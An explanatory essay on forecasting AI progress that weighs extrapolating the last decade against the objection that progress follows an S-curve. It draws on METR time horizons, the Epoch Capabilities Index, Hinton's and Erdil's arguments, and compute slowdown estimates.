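# Forecasting AI by looking back ten years, and the objection that progress follows an S-curve

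## What is being forecast, and the curves used to forecast it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will reach a given level of skill. Almost all these systems are neural networks, which are programs that use a very large number of adjustable values, arranged in layers, to turn an input such as a sentence or a picture into an output. Training adjusts the values over many examples until the outputs improve. Networks tend to improve further when developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power, a practice developers call scaling.

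In a look-back forecast, the forecaster compares what neural networks can do now with what they could do at an earlier date (the baseline), usually ten years ago, and expects a change of similar size over the next period of equal length. The method needs no theory of why networks improve, but the forecaster must decide what "similar size" means. If a town grew from 10,000 to 20,000 people in a decade, a forecaster using this method could expect it either to add another 10,000 people in the next decade or to double again.

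The usual objection is that growth of this kind follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens towards a ceiling. If AI is already near the flattening part, the last ten years include the steepest stretch of the curve, and projecting them forward will overestimate future progress. Someone can raise this objection without disputing any facts about the past decade.

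### Linear, exponential and logistic growth

Let h(t) stand for the level of some capability at time t, and h0 for its level at the start. Linear growth adds the same amount, a, in every year:

h(t) = h0 + a·t

Exponential growth multiplies the level by the same factor in every equal period:

h(t) = h0 · exp(k·t)

The constant k determines how fast the quantity grows. The quantity has a fixed doubling time of ln 2 / k, or about 0.69 / k, and forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis.

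The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

h(t) = L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0)))

Here L is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but does not pass. The inflection point, t0, is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. At t0 the exponential term equals 1, so the level is L/2. Long before t0, the exponential term is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the curve is close to exponential growth at rate k. The growth rate relative to the current level h is k(1 - h/L), which falls gradually as h rises. It is 99% of k when the level is 1% of the ceiling, and 50% of k at the inflection point.

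Suppose a capability measures 1 at the start and 4 two years later. All three curves can pass through those readings, or very close to them. The linear curve adds 1.5 a year. The exponential curve doubles every year. The logistic curve has the same k as the exponential but a ceiling of 1,000, which puts its inflection point almost exactly at year 10.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
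|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 13 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 16 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 19 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 20 | 31 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

The linear curve has diverged from the others by year 4. The exponential and the logistic differ by only 6% at year 6, which a modest measurement error could hide. They differ by a factor of two at year 10 and by a factor of about a thousand at year 20.

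A forecaster looking back from year 10 sees about thousandfold growth on the exponential curve and about five hundredfold growth on the logistic curve. Over the next ten years, the exponential curve grows about a thousandfold again, while the logistic curve only doubles. Projecting the past growth factor forward is therefore accurate for the exponential curve but far too high for the logistic curve. Projecting the amount added works well for the logistic curve in the second decade, when it adds 493 after adding 505 in the first, but fails in the third, when less than 1 remains to be added. The first two amounts nearly match only because year 10 is the inflection point, but the choice between projecting amounts and projecting factors matters whatever year she forecasts from.

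### METR's time horizon

AI capability has no natural unit to plot on a growth curve. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, measures it by the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which METR predicts the system will succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

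The researchers began with 170 tasks that a computer can score, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster. Skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, were timed on most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that limits the effect of a few very slow attempts. The researchers had to estimate the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

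Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, with software around it that let it use tools. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

p = σ(β · (log h - log t))

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the standard logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-x)), which turns any number into a probability. Each model has two fitted values, h and β, the slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

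With β set to 1, a round value for illustration, the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). A model with a two-hour horizon then has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance at two hours and a 20% chance at eight hours. This is close to the test results, in which horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%. Unlike a logistic growth curve, this function describes how one model's success falls with task length, so its shape implies nothing about progress over time.

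Plotting each model's horizon against its release date shows progress over time. OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, while OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, which is equivalent to an exponential curve, gave a doubling time of about seven months. METR has not fitted an S-curve, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown and because, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, small differences in early data can produce wildly different ceilings.

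The hours in a model's time horizon measure how hard a task is by the time a person needs for it, though people often misread them as how long the model can work unattended. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means something between being able to do half of all two-hour tasks and having an even chance at each one. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

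The person in the comparison is also competent but new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would often do the same job faster. A manager could not safely give a model with a two-hour horizon every task that takes under two hours. One of the original paper's main authors pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. On the illustrative slope above, such a model reaches 98% at tasks of about two and a half minutes, although METR's set of tasks was too small to measure reliability that high.

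Time horizon estimates for individual models are also imprecise. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that its confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left that could show the limit of its ability. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The overall trend is more stable than the individual estimates. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while individual horizons changed far more.

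### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon is based on one organisation's set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, instead combines existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over a whole decade, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to full marks, and scores near either limit do not separate better models from worse ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

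Combining benchmarks into a single scale requires statistics because different models have taken different tests. Epoch AI borrows from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The method rates a model as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. Each rating depends on the other, but both can be estimated because some models have taken more than one benchmark. If the same ten models take two benchmarks and all do worse on one of them, that one is harder, and a new model that has taken only the harder one can still be placed on the same scale as the ten.

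Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α · (C - D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores change around that point. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model line would need to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

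Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and reports a range of plausible values around each model's ECI. The estimates use only benchmark scores, not release dates or computing power, so a trend over time in the results cannot come from an assumption about dates.

The formula depends only on the gap between C and D, which leaves the zero point and the size of a unit arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. ECI scores are not percentages or counts, so 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130. The scores can be interpreted only through the formula, in which ten extra points multiply the odds of success (the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI.

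Even if the best models gain the same number of ECI points every year, their scores on each individual benchmark will trace an S-curve, because every benchmark has a maximum score of 100%. The ECI has no maximum, so it can keep rising as long as researchers supply harder benchmarks.

The same progress can look linear on Epoch AI's scale and exponential on METR's. Linear growth in ECI multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor each year, and exponential growth in the time horizon does the same for the odds on a task of a given length if the slope β stays constant. The words "linear" and "exponential" therefore mean little without a named scale. Equal steps on either scale may not be equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier for AI than the one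 from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Where the positions part

Forecasters take three positions on how to extend these curves. Some expect the next ten years to bring about as much change as the last ten did. Others expect progress to follow an S-curve and perhaps flatten soon. A third group accepts that a limit exists but denies that anyone can yet say when progress will reach it. They disagree about how well looking back has worked as a way to forecast, whether the data can reveal an S-curve before it bends, what the curves measure, and what could slow progress or prolong it.

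## The case for judging the next ten years by the last ten

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is probably the best-known person to forecast AI by looking back. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In 2023 he had retired from Google so that he could warn the public about AI more freely (Confino, 2024, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*). In a *New York Times* interview at the time, he asked people to compare AI with what it had been five years before. "Take the difference and propagate it forwards," he said. "That's scary" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*). Hinton had previously thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did.

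In June 2026 Hinton seemed to point the opposite way when he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that forecasting is like looking into fog, where people can see clearly for a year or two and nothing beyond that. He said nobody ten years earlier would have predicted the AI of 2026, and all he would say about AI ten years from now was that it is "something we can't predict now". The remark comes from an episode of Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast, which Kantrowitz wrote up in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. It also circulates through a transcript site, in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*.

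Hinton explained the physics behind the image on the programme StarTalk in February 2026, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). On a clear night, a car's tail lights look a quarter as bright at twice the distance. Fog also removes a fixed fraction of the light over every yard. If it lets through a thousandth of the light per 100 yards, a car at 200 yards looks 4,000 times dimmer than one at 100 yards, which is why fog looks like a wall.

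A similar problem arises when people approximate exponential growth with a slower-growing curve. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, the quadratic that matches its initial level, slope and curvature gives 1.93 after one year, when the true value is 2. After ten years it gives 32, when the true value is 1,024. A forecaster could find this method accurate for the first year and still get a forecast for the tenth that is far too low.

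StarTalk's host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, objected that this argument requires confidence that growth will stay exponential. Hinton agreed, but replied that the difficulty remains even if progress is only linear. To judge the next ten years, he said, people should look back ten years and ask how wrong they were about the present. He said that even enthusiasts like him would not have predicted a model that could answer any question at the level of "a not very good expert who occasionally tells fibs". This version of the argument assumes that people's expectations for the next ten years will be similarly wrong, whatever the shape of the growth curve.

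Hinton had given a reason for that failure in a late 2024 talk, Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*. He said the neural networks of the 1980s disappointed their builders mainly because they were too small. If researchers had promised then that a network a million times bigger, with a million times more data, would really work, it would have sounded like "a pathetic excuse", but it turned out to be true. Wright (2026), who interviewed Hinton in 1983, doubts that even Hinton fully saw at the time what his approach would make possible.

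### Three readings of the argument

Hinton's two remarks lead to different forecasts. Projecting the last ten years' change forward gives an estimate of how much AI will change (the *size reading*), while his fog image implies that people cannot tell what AI will be able to do (the *surprise reading*). Other forecasters fit a curve to past measurements and extend it (the *trend reading*). People often argue for one of these readings and conclude another.

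The size reading has these premises and conclusion:

- AI changed by a large amount between 2016 and 2026.
- Whatever produced that change will act about as strongly over the next ten years.
- Therefore AI will change by about as much again by 2036.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, expected the change in AI capabilities over the next decade to be "just as substantial" as the change over the last one.

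Under the size reading, a forecaster must first decide whether to add the same amount or multiply by the same factor, since either could be called a change "as large as the last one". The time horizon rose by about 110 minutes between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025. Adding the same amount over the next six years gives about 220 minutes in 2031, a level Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed in February 2026, even at the low end of its estimate. Multiplying by the same factor, about 3,300, instead gives about 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work.

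The causes of progress must also persist, and one of them, training computation (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), has grown very quickly. According to Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, took more than five million times as much as AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Hinton and two students had built ten years earlier. That is about 22 doublings. PaLM cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million to train, so another increase of the same size, at the same price per operation, would cost at least $45 trillion. The size reading therefore relies on computing becoming far cheaper, or on developers finding methods that need far less of it. Developers have been finding such methods, and Our World in Data notes that the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen exponentially.

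The surprise reading makes a claim about forecasters as much as about AI:

- In 2016, well-informed people did not foresee many of the AI abilities that matter most today.
- People in 2026 cannot see ten years ahead any better.
- Therefore the important abilities of 2036 will include some that are on nobody's list now.

"Nobody" is too strong if a list can contain broad predictions. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second, combined this with the historical growth of computing power, and predicted human-level AI for 2029. Human-level AI would be able to answer questions and write programs, so his list included those abilities in a sense. The surprise reading is more plausible as a claim about particular abilities and roughly when they will arrive. Anyone defending it also needs a reason to think that forecasters have not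 learned from their mistakes. People who underestimated AI in 2016 may since have corrected for that error, or overcorrected.

The surprise reading also doesn't indicate whether progress will be faster or slower than people expect. An unexpected stall in 2028 would also be a surprise, and Hinton's own 2016 forecast about radiologists turned out too optimistic. Someone who expects an S-curve can therefore accept that the next decade is unpredictable and still reject the claim that it will bring as much change as the last.

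The trend reading is the most precise:

- A measured quantity has followed a particular curve for several years.
- The causes behind it will keep growing as they have so far.
- Therefore its value in a future year will be close to the value on the extended curve.

Forecasters can extrapolate from METR's doubling time for the time horizon. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made an earlier forecast of this kind, which Our World in Data describes. She used the growth of training computation to estimate when developers could train a system with enough computation to match the human brain. In 2022 she put a 50% probability on "transformative AI" being developed by 2040. The term means AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

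A trend forecast needs enough data to choose the right curve and a measure that tracks what the forecaster cares about. Other people can check its numbers and dates, which is much harder to do with a forecast of "about as much change again". But it covers only what someone has measured. A forecaster who in 2012 had correctly predicted the five-million-fold increase in training computation would still not have known that PaLM, the model at the end of that increase, would be able to explain jokes.

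### Reasons to expect another large change

Past progress cannot by itself show that its causes will persist, so the strongest versions of the view include a separate argument. Erdil bases his on the human brain, which he estimates performs about 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 over the first 30 years of life. The largest AI training runs passed 10^24 operations around 2023. For most tasks, developers can also collect as much data as a person sees in a lifetime. On this argument, if AI still cannot do something that people can, the main thing missing is a good enough learning algorithm, and the brain proves that one exists.

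Erdil then estimates how soon researchers might find it. He assumes that evolution used at most about 10^45 operations to find the brain's algorithm, and that AI developers have so far used at most about 10^30 in total. These figures are 15 factors of ten apart. If the computation needed is equally likely to fall within any of those factors, and developers' total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover three of the 15 and have a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% because his model may be wrong. He thinks the true chance is higher, since developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

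This estimate depends mostly on the assumption of equal likelihood, which Erdil offers as a conservative way of handling ignorance. Assuming instead that useful algorithms are concentrated near the ones researchers already have would give a much higher number, and assuming that they are mostly far away would give a lower one. The comparison with the brain is a stronger argument. It gives a reason to think that AI in 2025 was still well below what is physically possible, and so had room for another large change, but it is much less useful for judging whether that change would take ten years.

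### From 2016 to 2026

Erdil's main example is a table that Andrew Ng drew up in November 2016 for an article aimed at business executives, *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (Ng, 2016). Ng then led about 1,200 people working on AI at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and had earlier founded the Google Brain research team. The article is a useful baseline because he wrote it at the time. Someone recalling 2016 later might easily make its AI look better or worse than it was.

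Ng wrote that almost all recent progress had come from systems that took an input, A, and quickly produced a simple response, B. Two examples from his table are photo tagging, where A is a picture and B is whether there are people in it, and speech recognition, where A is an audio clip and B is its transcript. Developers built these systems by supervised learning, training a network on many examples of A paired with the correct B. A photo tagger needed tens to hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio.

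Ng also offered the rule of thumb that if a typical person could do a mental task with less than one second of thought, AI could probably automate it at the time or soon afterwards. His examples included spotting suspicious behaviour in security video, deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online. He thought a breakthrough might bring higher levels of intelligence, but saw "no clear path yet" to them.

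Erdil points out that the table leaves out question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. These were the abilities people most associated with AI by 2025.

The change in language is the easiest to see. In 2016 a network could turn speech into text, but it could not discuss what the speaker had said. By February 2026, Hinton could describe models that answered questions on any subject like a mediocre expert. He also said that language models had been no good at mathematics a few years earlier and that some were now winning gold medals. In programming, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, compared with one second in Ng's rule. The ratio doesn't measure progress, because Ng was describing work that AI could take over, while the time horizon allows for failure half the time. Still, no reader of Ng's article would have expected a program to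 attempt a 12-hour task.

The vision tasks in Ng's article all involve recognising what is in a picture. Our World in Data describes how, by 2022, models could also generate pictures. A user could ask for a Pomeranian in a crown on a king's throne, with two tiger soldiers standing beside it, and get a photorealistic image within seconds.

Games fit the pattern less well. They are missing from Ng's table too, but AI was already very good at some of them. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what AI could do at about the same time, opens with a series of victories, including the 2016 defeat of a world Go champion by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo. A program that already beats the champion has little room left to improve by that standard, so later progress has mostly meant playing a wider range of games. *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*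 (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, covers games as one of four domains and traces progress from simple Atari games to complex strategy games that require long-term planning.

| Field | What AI could do in 2016 | What it could do by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Detect people in a photo (Ng) | Make a photorealistic image from a written description (Our World in Data, 2022) |
| Language | Transcribe speech (Ng) | Answer questions on any subject like a mediocre expert (Hinton in The Singju Post, February 2026) |
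| Programming | Not in Ng's table | Complete half of software tasks that take a professional 12 hours (METR, February 2026) |
| Mathematics | Not in Ng's table | Win gold medals (Hinton in The Singju Post, February 2026) |
| Games | Beat a world champion at Go (Center for Data Innovation); not in Ng's table | Play complex strategy games that need long-term planning (Ngo, 2023) |

The entries on the right are minimums, since each records what AI could do by its own date and models have improved since.

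So many abilities were missing partly because of how developers built AI at the time. Under supervised learning, each new ability needed its own set of labelled examples. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which already contains the correct answer. One model trained this way can learn translation, question answering and programming together. A forecaster who assumed that progress would mean more pairs of A and B, with better accuracy on each, would have had no reason to expect one model to learn so many abilities.

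Ng's table is weaker evidence for the surprise reading than it first appears. He was telling executives what they could use, and he made no forecast for 2026. Some abilities missing from his table also existed already in early forms. IBM's Watson had beaten two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, so a machine could already answer some kinds of question, and a 2014 system could generate a crude, pixelated face in black and white. The main thing people in 2016 failed to foresee was how good and how general these abilities would become, and that a single model would have so many of them. That is still a large failure, but the early systems suggest that the abilities of 2036 may already exist as unimpressive research projects. If so, a careful observer could list at least some of them.

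### Ngo's comparison across four domains

In a May 2023 essay, Ngo made a similar comparison over the previous decade, covering vision, games, language-based tasks and science. He wrote that vision and games have fewer practical uses but show the pace of progress especially vividly.

His account of images illustrates the method. Early research on image recognition dealt with simple cases such as handwriting, and AI later outperformed people on many sets of test images. Image generation improved in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The first of these produced only very simple or blurry pictures, but within a decade models were producing photorealistic ones. Video came later. In 2019 almost every generated clip was noticeably malformed, and researchers then moved on to making videos from written prompts.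 His examples from science include predicting the shapes of proteins and finding mathematical proofs.

Ngo drew three claims from these examples. First, AI's abilities had improved so much that it was becoming hard to name tasks it could not do. Second, the progress had come mainly from scaling up a handful of fairly simple algorithms, with little help from a deeper scientific understanding of why they work. Third, very few people had predicted anything near this pace, but many of those who did also thought that AI might threaten human existence in the coming decades.

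The claim about scaling matters most for forecasting the next ten years. If the past decade's progress had depended on a series of brilliant ideas, a forecaster would have to guess whether researchers would keep having them. If it depended mainly on scale, she can ask how much further developers can increase computation and data, which is easier to answer. The view that progress comes mainly from scale is therefore easier to defend while scaling continues than if scaling becomes too expensive.

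Ngo's essay mainly describes the past, but *Case Studies in Public & Private Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, a casebook that includes it, asks students to extrapolate the improvements by another few years and consider what AI will be able to do then.

### Why people underrate the change

People who forecast by looking back tend to think that most others underestimate AI because they lack a baseline. One explanation is that people get used to new technology. Our World in Data observes that even quite recent computer technology soon feels ancient, and that people easily forget how new the things they use every day are. In 2012 no machine could reliably recognise images or language at a human level. Ten years later phones were sorting their owners' photos and transcribing dictation, and few people thought either was remarkable. People who take each advance for granted as it arrives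 may not notice how much has changed over a decade.

The essayist Gwern suspects that another cause is the gap between the best AI and the AI that most people encounter. In 2000 the best system anywhere was little better than what ran on a home computer, because all AI was poor. By the time of PaLM the gap was vast, and someone who knew AI only through Amazon's Alexa had little sense of what the leading models could do. A ten-year comparison does not help much if it uses a weak example of current AI.

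People also judge AI by its present faults. When Our World in Data surveyed the field in December 2022, AI could not yet write long, coherent texts, and the article left open whether progress would slow, or even end, before it could. Models now write such texts routinely. Erdil argues that many current arguments about the built-in limits of generative AI would have done badly if made in 2016 about the AI of that time. Hinton's mediocre expert sometimes makes things up, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on its answers, but it is still an advance on 2016, when no such system existed.

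The faults are still evidence that a decade of rapid progress can leave some problems in place. Models were inventing facts in 2022 and were still doing so in 2026. Ten-year comparisons tend to hide this because people who make them choose the most striking examples. A photorealistic tiger beside a blurry face from 2014 shows how much the best images have improved, but not how often a model gets an ordinary request wrong. Our World in Data itself warned that AI did much worse in some real settings than in tests.

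The choice of starting date can also exaggerate the speed of progress. An Our World in Data chart scores AI in several domains on a scale where -100 is the first AI result in that domain and 0 is human performance. Handwriting and speech recognition took more than a decade to approach the human level, while AI passed it within a few years in newer domains such as language understanding. Part of that difference comes from when researchers started measuring. If they had begun testing language understanding ten years earlier, the chart would show a long, slow climb leading to the same systems.

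## The case that progress follows an S-curve and may soon flatten

People who raise the S-curve objection argue that progress in AI, like other kinds of growth, depends on limited inputs. Bacteria in a dish multiply until they run out of food or space, and a company's sales stop growing once everyone who wants its product has bought one. An AI forecast that leaves out such limits is incomplete, they argue, even if it fits the past perfectly.

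The logistic function includes a limit through its relative growth rate, k(1 - h/L). If the ceiling L is the total amount of some resource and h is the amount growth has already used, the term in brackets is the share that remains. A forecaster who extends an exponential curve forever treats this term as 1, and so assumes the resource is unlimited.

Leaving out a distant limit is often reasonable. Engineers treat the force of a spring as proportional to how far it is stretched, which works well for small stretches, although any spring will deform if pulled hard enough. A forecaster could similarly defend an exponential curve as a good description of the next few years. But exponential growth quickly leaves the range where the approximation works. If a quantity doubles every year, it reaches a limit 1,000 times its present level in about ten years, and a limit a million times its present level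 in about twenty.

This argument shows that growth ends, but not that it ends as smoothly and symmetrically as a logistic curve. Growth can continue at full speed until it hits a hard limit, or overshoot and collapse, as an animal population can when it eats its food faster than the food grows back. It can also resume when a new technology with a higher ceiling replaces an old one, so a long period of growth may consist of several successive S-curves.

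### Three versions of the objection

Someone who says that AI follows an S-curve could be making any of these claims:

- AI progress has a ceiling somewhere.
- AI progress will flatten before it reaches a particular level, such as the ability to do all of a human researcher's work.
- AI progress has already begun to flatten.

Chips, electricity and money are finite, so it takes little evidence to show that progress has a ceiling, but the existence of a ceiling does not refute a ten-year forecast. The table shows how much a capability would grow in ten years under different ceilings if it followed a logistic curve and initially doubled every year.

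| Ceiling, as a multiple of the present level | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1,024-fold |
| 1,000,000 | 1,023-fold |
| 10,000 | 929-fold |
| 1,000 | 506-fold |
| 100 | 91-fold |
| 10 | 9.9-fold |

A ceiling 10,000 times the present level lowers the result by less than 10%, but a ceiling ten times the present level makes the exponential forecast about a hundred times too high. A critic who uses the objection against a ten-year forecast therefore has to show that the ceiling is low relative to the growth the forecaster expects.

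A critic who claims that progress will flatten before a particular level must estimate the ceiling. This means identifying a scarce input, working out how much of it is left, and estimating how much capability the remaining supply can provide. The critic must also name the level, because AI that stopped improving just below the level of a competent programmer would have very different effects from AI that stopped far above every human expert, though both would follow an S-curve.

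Evidence that progress has already begun to flatten would have to show that recent gains are smaller than earlier ones by more than the measurement error, on a scale with no maximum score. If progress follows a logistic curve, the claim that it has begun to flatten is bold, because less than one doubling remains after the inflection point. Suppose the time horizon had reached its inflection point with GPT-5, in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The ceiling would then have been twice that, or about 4 hours and 34 minutes. Six months later, even the low end of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, above that ceiling.

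A later inflection point is much harder to rule out. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that three exact measurements would determine a logistic curve, but METR's measurements are far from exact. A team from the Wharton business school nevertheless fitted flattening curves to METR's data in early 2026. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay critical of the S-curve objection, ranks this attempt first among its examples of wrongly identified S-curves.

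### An epidemic and the airspeed record

A ceiling is easiest to forecast when people can count what the growth uses up. An epidemic uses up people who can still catch the disease. Suppose ten people bring a new infection into a town of 10,000 where nobody is immune, and each case infects two others at first. In a standard epidemic model, new cases roughly double with each round of infection, and after six rounds about 1,130 people have caught the disease. After nine rounds, nearly half the town has had it. By then, many of the people a new case would have infected are immune, so each case infects fewer than one other person and new cases fall. The total levels off at about 8,000.

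The model gives this ceiling directly. If each early case infects R others, the share of the town that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies:

z = 1 - exp(-R · z)

The solution is about 58% when R is 1.5, 80% when R is 2 and 94% when R is 3. A health official who knows the town's size and the approximate value of R can estimate the ceiling while the curve still looks exponential, although a vaccine or a change in people's behaviour could make the estimate wrong. Total cases grew about 113-fold in the first six rounds. If she assumed the same growth over the next six, she would forecast about 128,000 cases in a town of 10,000 people.

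The world airspeed record is harder to forecast because the technology changed. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* counts three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, which use the aircraft's speed to compress incoming air. Engineers improved each type until it neared its limits and then replaced it with a better one. In 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt set a record of 755 km/h. In 1976 the SR-71, an American spy plane whose engines worked partly as ramjets at high speed, reached about 3,530 km/h.

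In 1976, a forecaster looking back 37 years would have seen the air speed record rise almost fivefold, and could have expected it to reach about 16,500 km/h by 2013. The 1976 record still stands, and physics alone doesn't explain why. The X-15, an experimental American rocket plane, had already flown at about 7,270 km/h in 1967, but its flight didn't count for the record because a bomber had carried it into the air. A faster aircraft that could take off by itself would have been very expensive to build, and no government wanted one enough to pay for it.

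An engineer in 1939 could have been right about the limits of propellers and still badly wrong about the future speed of aircraft. AI forecasters face the same difficulty, since a limit on one way of building AI may not apply to the next. They can count chips and estimate how much text exists, but they have no equivalent of the town's population, because nobody knows how much capability those inputs can produce. The end of the airspeed record's rise also suggests that progress can stop well below any physical limit if the next step costs more than anyone will pay.

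### Gains that can happen only once

Critics can object to a look-back forecast even without knowing the ceiling, by pointing to past gains that cannot recur. Someone who goes from 10 hours of paid work a week to 40 quadruples her income. She cannot quadruple it again by working more hours, because that would take 160 of the week's 168 hours. Her past income is therefore a poor guide to her future income, even if her records are accurate.

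AI developers have made at least two gains of this kind. They have moved from small research budgets to spending billions of dollars, and from training on small collections of text to using much of the useful text that is publicly available. Copying human expertise may be a third. A model that learns from human writing can imitate what experts know, but it has nobody to imitate beyond that point. This limit is weaker where a computer can score the results. Game-playing programs, for example, passed the best human players by practising against themselves.

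*Slowdown After 2028* (2025) applies the argument to the computation available for the largest training runs, which it estimates is growing about 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing contributes a factor of about 1.4, and growth in spending contributes most of the rest. At this rate, training computation would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If spending then stopped growing, only the factor of 1.4 would remain. Computation would grow only about 7.5-fold over the next six years, and another 2,000-fold increase would take about 22 years, until 2050.

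One reader of the essay replied that chip production would keep growing and put the later growth rate at 1.56-fold a year, which would shorten the 22 years to about 17. Another expected no obvious slowdown until around 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make full use of the computation they already have. The forecast also applies only if AI is not commercially successful enough by about 2029 to justify further growth in spending, and its spending assumptions date from spring 2025. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, that larger projects take longer to complete.

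Slower growth in computation would slow progress even if scaling continued to work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scaling laws, the finding that each tenfold increase in training computation tends to improve a model's performance by a predictable amount. Developers get a tenfold increase about every 22 months when computation grows 3.55-fold a year, but would wait almost seven years if it grew 1.4-fold a year. If each tenfold increase brought an equal improvement, the gains from scaling would arrive about a quarter as fast. Performance measured this way would keep rising along a shallower line, with no ceiling. The argument from one-time gains therefore supports a forecast of slower progress better than an S-curve.

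*Slowdown After 2028* also considers whether reasoning training could be a one-time gain. This training teaches a model to work in steps before answering, mostly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers compared models before and after the training, counting a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the problems. This suggests that the training mostly helped models find answers they could already reach with enough tries. If so, the original model's abilities would limit what the training could add. However, the experiment covered only a modest amount of training, and the essay allows that much more of it might create new abilities.

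Developers can partly overcome the limited supply of text by paying people to produce more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that recent gains have come mainly from more and better data, with at least hundreds of experts writing examples and marking schemes for each skill. Developers can repeat this for one skill after another, but they have to pay each time, whereas a single collection of public text improved models at almost everything.

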